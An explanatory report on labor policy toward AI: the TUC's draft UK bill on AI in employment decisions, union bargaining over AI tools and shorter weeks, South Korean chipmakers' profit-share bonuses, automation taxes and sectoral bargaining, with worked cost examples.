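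On June 1, the software ranks an agent near the bottom and her manager dismisses her. If she learns of the decision that day, she has three months to ask for a written explanation and six months to ask for a human to reconsider it. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to change the decision. The employer normally has 28 days to answer each request. It is better for her to ask for the explanation first, because the employer doesn't have to explain a decision it has already reconsidered.

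The draft has a serious weakness, because it lets an employer refuse requests for both an explanation and a human review if it is not "reasonably practicable" to provide an explanation. The exception makes some sense for explanations, but a manager can reconsider a dismissal without knowing how the software produced its score. Employers whose systems are hardest to explain could therefore avoid a human review most easily.

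The agent could also take her case to an employment tribunal, the court that hears workplace disputes in Britain. Her dismissal would be automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making. The employer would have to prove that its reliance was fair, and the tribunal would examine whether the employer had carried out the assessment, consultation and other steps. She could claim from her first day in the job, without the qualifying period that applies to ordinary unfair dismissal. She could also ask for interim relief, which can continue her pay until the tribunal decides the case.

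The employer's best defense would be that it dismissed her for poor performance and that the software only measured it. The outcome might then depend on whether the manager listened to any of the calls.

### Discrimination and access to data

Suppose the agent has a speech impairment and suspects that the software marked her down for it. Under the Equality Act 2010, she must first present facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, which is difficult when she can't see how the software works. The bill would make the employer prove that neither it nor the system discriminated.

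An employer that couldn't prove this would still have a defense if it had audited the system for discrimination before using it, put safeguards in place, and neither created nor modified the system itself. But if staff used the consultation to persuade the call center to modify the software, the call center would lose this defense. This gives employers a reason to buy a standard product and leave it unmodified, which works against the TUC's aim of giving workers influence over the technology.

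The bill would also ban some systems from these decisions. If the software inferred the agent's mood from her voice, the employer could not use it in a high-risk decision that harmed her.

Her union could request the data on its members that the employer uses for AI decisions, going back up to 52 weeks. The employer would have two months to supply it, anonymized unless the members agreed otherwise. The union could then check, for example, whether part-time agents consistently scored lower than full-time ones. It would get data only on its own members, who could opt out, so the results might prove little if few people in the workplace had joined.

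### Objections and the bill's status

Employers could object that the definition of high-risk decisions is too broad. A manager who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates for promotion is using AI to support a significant decision, so the employer would first need a risk assessment and a month's consultation. The assessment must also describe the system's "value chain", including how the developer acquired its training data, which a company that buys the software may not know. The draft partly addresses these problems by allowing employers to omit details that are not reasonably practicable to provide, and by letting ministers exempt firms with fewer than ten employees. The TUC also argues that employers would benefit from clear rules, and cites a poll in which 69% of working adults in the UK said employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI.

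The Conservative government in office when the TUC published the bill preferred to have existing regulators apply broad principles, and warned that strict laws could hold back innovation. Labour won the election that July. Its Employment Rights Act 2025 made many changes that unions had sought but left out the AI rights in the TUC's bill, which remains a proposal. If Parliament passed the bill, most of it would not take effect for two years unless ministers chose an earlier date. The draft also leaves the maximum compensation for most breaches blank, so it is hard to say how much it would deter a large employer.

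### Whether a say leads to a share

Rights to notice and negotiation can change what employers do when a union can enforce them. Managers at Politico introduced AI reporting tools that made errors, without permission from the journalists' union, the NewsGuild. The union took the case to arbitration and management dismantled the tools, Axios reports. The NewsGuild has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions, so one well-publicized win is little evidence of how the rest work in practice. Nurses have persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over AI systems but have not been able to stop hospitals from using them.

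Some contracts also protect jobs. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, which AFT (2026) lists among its recent successes, bars layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI. The university could still leave posts empty when people retire, or blame a layoff on its budget.

A say in decisions can win workers money if it lets their union delay something the employer wants. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 workers, AI lets the owners cut 20 jobs and save $24,000 a week, which is also a week's pay for those 20 people. If the firm must negotiate for eight weeks before cutting the jobs, the delay costs it $192,000. It could offer each of the 20 up to eight weeks' severance pay for an immediate agreement and be no worse off. However, the job cuts save about $1.25 million a year, so the workers would get at most around 15% of the first year's savings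 and nothing after that.

The TUC's bill would give a union less to bargain with, because the employer could consult while still testing the software, without delaying its plans. The bill is also limited to AI that helps make decisions about workers and doesn't cover AI that does their work. If the firm's managers chose the 20 people to lay off without using AI, the bill would not apply, though British law already requires consultation over 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days. In those talks the union could propose a 32-hour week for all 100 workers instead, but the employer could refuse.

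## Demands for a direct share of productivity gains

Some unions ask directly for a share of the savings from AI. Most of them want it as time off or pay, and some want governments to tax the companies that gain from replacing workers.

### A shorter week at full pay

The United Auto Workers demanded a 32-hour week at full pay when it struck Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in 2023, but did not get it. Its president, Shawn Fain, raised the demand again at a press conference on AI with Senator Sanders and said the working class must get its "fair share", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*.

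Smaller groups of workers have won shorter weeks. Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?*, an article by the director of the US campaign for a 32-hour week, describes several cases. Staff at Kickstarter, a fundraising website, won a 32-hour week in 2021 and struck for 42 days in 2025 to keep it. Their contract is based on their doing all their old work in 80% of the time, so the company could argue for ending the arrangement if output falls. Local government workers in San Juan County, Washington, got shorter hours in place of a meaningful raise, which the county said it couldn't afford, so their case is weak evidence that employers will share productivity gains.

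In August 2025, the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national federation, proposed shorter hours to a government economic meeting. Green Left's *ACTU floats four-day work week with no loss of pay* (2025) reports that the options included a four-day week, more rostered days off and longer annual leave, with no loss of pay, overtime rates or minimum staffing levels. In 2026, some Australians began to discuss a three-day week. The unions are still formally campaigning for a four-day week, a 35-hour week or a nine-day fortnight, according to People Matters' *Australian unions eye three-day week as AI reshapes work*.

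Meeting these demands would require very different productivity gains. The table shows how much output per hour must rise to keep total output the same, and how long that would take at the latest US rate of productivity growth, 2.1% a year.

| Change from a five-day week | Rise in output per hour | Years at 2.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-day fortnight | 11% | 5 |
| Four days | 25% | 11 |
| Three days | 67% | 25 |

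A three-day week requires people to do their work in 40% less time. That is the saving in the writing experiment Barr describes, but few jobs consist only of writing short reports.

### Trial results and employers' objections

Labor Notes reports that 97% of employers in North American pilots of the four-day week kept it afterward, that revenue rose 30% and that resignations fell 23%. Employers chose to join, so the pilots probably attracted firms that expected the schedule to suit them. Revenue also depends on prices and demand, so the shorter week may have had little to do with the increase.

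Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries before and after a six-month trial of a four-day week at full pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, while employees at 12 comparison companies that kept their usual hours showed no such pattern. The researchers did not assign the schedule at random, and the organizations reorganized their work before the trial to make it more efficient. The results are good evidence that workers benefit, but weaker evidence about whether a typical employer could afford the change. The study also did not test whether AI frees up the time for a shorter week.

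Employers object most strongly to a four-day week in jobs where someone has to be present. A hospital ward that always needs one nurse on duty must fill 168 hours a week. That takes 4.4 full-time nurses on Australia's standard 38 hours, and 5.5 on a four-day week of 30.4 hours. If pay and staffing levels stay the same, the ward's wage bill rises by a quarter. Even if AI shortens a nurse's paperwork, the ward still needs a nurse at night. People Matters reports similar worries about retail, hospitality and small businesses, and says a parliamentary review found mixed results from trials.

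Polls also make a four-day week look less costly than it is. Green Left cites one in which 66% of Australians favored four days on the same pay and 13% opposed it. The question asked people to assume they would still do the same amount of work, which avoids the problem of cost but gives employers a reason to speed up the work.

Australian dockworkers have the most specific claim. The Maritime Union of Australia wants a 28-hour week at full pay for workers whose jobs are at risk from automation at the ports company DP World, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026). They now work 32 to 35 hours a week, according to Freight News' *Dockworkers demand 28-hour week over AI*. The union says automation could cut up to 1,000 jobs, about 60% of the total.

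By those figures, if 60% of the working hours disappear, cutting the week from 35 hours to 28 would save only about 170 of the 1,000 jobs. Saving all of them would take a 14-hour week. The union also has little power to force this change, because it can't legally strike until its contract expires in 2028.

### Claims for higher pay

A union could instead ask for a raise that matches the gain. Christy Hoffman is general secretary of UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions in 150 countries. In *Why empowered workers are vital for reaping the full benefits of AI*, she cites a study in which AI cut the length of call-center calls by 14%, and asks whether the agents will be paid more for answering more calls. An agent whose calls are 14% shorter can answer about 16% more, so a 16% raise would leave the wage cost of each call unchanged. To make that claim, a union needs the employer's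 call records and evidence that the software caused the change. The employer can reply that it paid for the software.

The TUC's 2025 proposals on AI relied more on government than on wage bargaining. The TUC wanted ministers to attach conditions to public funding for AI so that companies would not take the money and replace their staff. It also wanted workers on company boards. Worker directors could argue for raises or shorter hours, but the other directors could outvote them unless workers held half the seats.

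### Profit shares at South Korea's chipmakers

The largest sums unions have won from the AI boom are bonuses at two South Korean companies that make memory chips for AI data centers. The bonuses come from profits on chip sales, not from the workers' own use of AI, but the agreements show how a profit share works and what opposition it provokes.

In September 2025, SK hynix agreed to put 10% of its annual operating profit into a bonus pool for ten years and to abolish its bonus cap of about half a year's salary. It would pay 80% of each year's bonus immediately and the rest over the next two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Labor and Management Reach Tentative Agreement on 6% Wage Increase*. Profits then rose sharply, and Cho and Song (2026), in *SK Hanik, with '700 Million Performance Bonuses,' Agrees to Pay 60%*, calculate that an operating profit of 250 trillion won would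 give workers an average of 710 million won each (about $520,000).

A tenth of profit is worth so much at SK hynix because the company would make a profit of about 7.1 billion won, or $5.2 million, per worker. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 workers, the owners make a profit of $80,000 a week if they keep the whole gain from AI. A 10% profit share would give each worker $80 a week, while passing on the whole gain would give each a $400 raise. With the profit share, labor would receive 64% of the firm's income, still well below the 75% it received before AI.

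SK hynix changed its bonus terms within a year. In August 2026 its negotiators and union leaders agreed to pay 60% of the bonus in company shares, but production workers rejected the deal. They then approved an even split between cash and shares, with 57% in favor, according to *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026). Workers now carry more of the risk, because their shares can lose value just as their next bonus shrinks. The company may also defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss. Some employees formed a new union in protest, and a group of shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that such bonuses need shareholders' approval.

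The 2025 agreement also set off a dispute at Samsung Electronics, a larger rival. Membership of Samsung's main union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026, as workers compared their bonuses with those at SK hynix, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union threatened a strike that could have disrupted global chip supply. In May it won a ten-year bonus scheme for about 78,000 employees, worth roughly $370,000 each in 2026 (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). The bonus pool is 10.5% of the chip business's performance earnings.

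Samsung's phone, television and appliance workers got shares worth 6 million won, or about $4,400. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) reports that their union now wants 1,000 shares for each of them. Samsung defends giving chip workers more by citing the divisions' different results. But the chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023 while Samsung kept investing heavily, and a lawmaker suggested at a hearing in October 2026 that profits from phones and appliances had helped pay for that investment (Kwon, 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장*). If so, the workers who got the least helped make the later bonuses possible. The union's leader said the union would consider in 2027 how to recognize the contribution of subcontractors' employees.

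### The backlash against profit shares

Unions elsewhere in South Korea soon asked for more. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) lists demands for up to 15% of operating profit at the internet company Kakao and up to 30% of consolidated profit at Hyundai Motor. Hyundai's union also said no robot could enter the company's factories without the union's agreement. This demand is closer to a bargain over the use of AI than the chip bonuses are, because the robots would do the members' own work.

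Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, called the bonus deals almost a "free option" for workers, because they collect in a boom and South Korean law makes it hard to dismiss them in a slump. He has a point about job security, but workers do lose money in a bad year. Samsung's chip staff, for example, got no performance bonus for 2023. Shareholders have a stronger case against the length of the deals. A ten-year formula that looked modest in 2025 committed SK hynix to payouts that neither side seems to have foreseen.

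On September 3, 2026, South Korea's labor ministry issued guidelines under which employers don't have to bargain over bonuses set at a fixed percentage of profit, though they may choose to. The ministry argued that demands for such bonuses harm shareholders and restrict business decisions too much (The Korea Times, *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining*, 2026). Under the guidelines, employers also don't have to bargain over the decision to introduce AI or robots, but the guidelines don't bind the courts (Lim, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*, 2026). Unions can still bargain over some consequences of that decision, such as moving workers to other jobs.

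The South Korean government's distinction between types of bonus is hard to defend. A union may be able to strike for a lump sum or a percentage of salary, but not for a share of profit that produces the same amount. Park (2026) reports in *'N% 성과급'에 선 그은 정부* that the Federation of Korean Trade Unions called this arbitrary, while employers wanted the ministry to rule out disputes over AI-related job transfers as well. A lump sum does limit what the company owes if profits are higher than expected, which would have saved SK hynix a great deal.

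### Taxes on AI that replaces workers

Profit shares and shorter weeks do not help people who have already lost their jobs. In Eco-Business' *Give workers a say in AI rollout, says union head*, Hoffman argues that companies that develop or use AI should pay taxes in proportion to its impact, which would shift part of the tax burden onto them. Jake Field, national secretary of the Australian dockers' union, says that DP World contributes to Australia only through payroll tax and its workers' income tax, and that robots pay neither (Green Left's *Maritime union calls out DP World's AI union-busting push*). Where governments tax wages more heavily than machines, a company can lower its tax bill by automating even if the machine is no cheaper than the worker.

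Critics object that a tax on automation discourages useful investment. Suppose the example firm can spend $8,000 a week on AI to cut 20 jobs and save $24,000 in wages. A levy of $500 a week for each lost job would take $10,000, leaving a gain of $6,000, so the firm still goes ahead. If the AI costs $16,000, the firm would gain $8,000 without the levy but lose $2,000 with it, so it keeps the workers. The levy therefore mainly stops investment in AI that would save the firm little money.

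The amount owed would be harder to determine. A firm that cuts 20 jobs after buying AI may also have lost customers, so AI may not account for all the cuts. A new rival that opens with 80 workers instead of 100 would owe nothing because it dismissed nobody, even though it employs no more people than the first firm. Hollywood's proposed "Tilly tax" avoided much of this problem because each acting role has a minimum price. A general tax on profits would also be easier to collect, but firms that use no AI would have to pay it, and workers would benefit only if the government spent the money on them.

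In *Strike while AI is hot*, the British think tank IPPR proposes a "worker support levy" that doesn't depend on measuring AI's effects. The levy would pay into a shared fund, and workers would choose whether to spend their part on training, legal help or union membership. This would help people change jobs or bargain, but it wouldn't give them more money when AI made their employer richer.

### The 1960 longshore agreement and the Teamsters

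In 1960, the US West Coast longshore union accepted mechanization in exchange for a fixed sum. It signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the port employers. The union gave up work rules that had required larger crews and lighter loads, and the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. Including an earlier payment of $1.5 million, the total was $29 million.

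The money funded early retirement and a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced the work. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service could receive $7,920. The employers also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen. The agreement's main terms concerned money and job security, although Labor Notes counts it as a cut in the working week from 40 hours to 35.

The deal protected the men who already had secure places, but partly registered and casual workers, who did the same work when there was enough of it, had no claim on the fund. As shipping containers spread, the ports needed fewer people, and much of the loss fell on workers who were never hired. Because the payment was fixed, employers also kept any savings above it. Longshoremen struck the West Coast ports in 1971, partly over who would handle containers and how much pay the employers would guarantee.

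The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million workers, including many truck drivers, have tried to keep human drivers in vehicles. Peter Finn, a vice president of the union, says it accepts technology that improves work but will "stand up" to automation meant to eliminate labor costs when companies don't share the gains (Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). The union and its allies got California's legislature to pass a bill banning self-driving trucks without a human aboard, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it twice. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

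Requiring a driver in the truck preserves the job but eliminates most of the savings, leaving little to share. Finn's condition suggests that the Teamsters might accept driverless trucks for the right price. But the longshoremen could bargain with one association for the whole coast, while the companies that develop driverless trucks often don't employ the drivers they would replace, so the Teamsters have no contract with them to reopen. This helps explain why the Teamsters have turned to legislatures.

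### Bargaining for a whole industry

Most US workers are in a weaker position than the Teamsters because they have no union. Even when workers do win a share of the gains, competitors can undercut their employer.

Suppose the example firm moves its 100 workers to 32 hours at full pay, while a rival uses the same AI to cut 20 jobs. The rival's payroll falls to $96,000 a week, so it can lower its price from $40 to $34 and still leave $40,000 for its owners. The first firm will lose customers if it keeps its price at $40, but if it matches the rival's price, its owners will get only $16,000 and will press for job cuts.

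Sectoral bargaining sets terms for all the employers in an industry, including those whose workers have no union. The Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank, argues in *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* that a large union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes, and that bargaining across an industry can help. If two competing firms both had to offer a 32-hour week, neither could gain an advantage by refusing.

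US law is an obstacle to demands for a share of productivity gains because the National Labor Relations Act, which governs most private-sector bargaining, prevents states from writing their own bargaining rules. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes that Congress let states write their own rules for bargaining with several employers over AI. It also discusses industry standard boards, on which representatives of workers and employers help the government set minimum terms. These boards could cover workplaces where no union has enough members to call a strike.

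A single rule for a whole industry would suit some employers badly. If AI saved a large insurer a quarter of its working hours but a small one almost nothing, a compulsory 32-hour week would raise the small firm's costs without a productivity gain to offset them. A profit share would vary with each firm's results, but companies could shift profits to a parent or an overseas affiliate. An industry agreement would also do little to stop foreign competitors from cutting jobs and lowering their prices.
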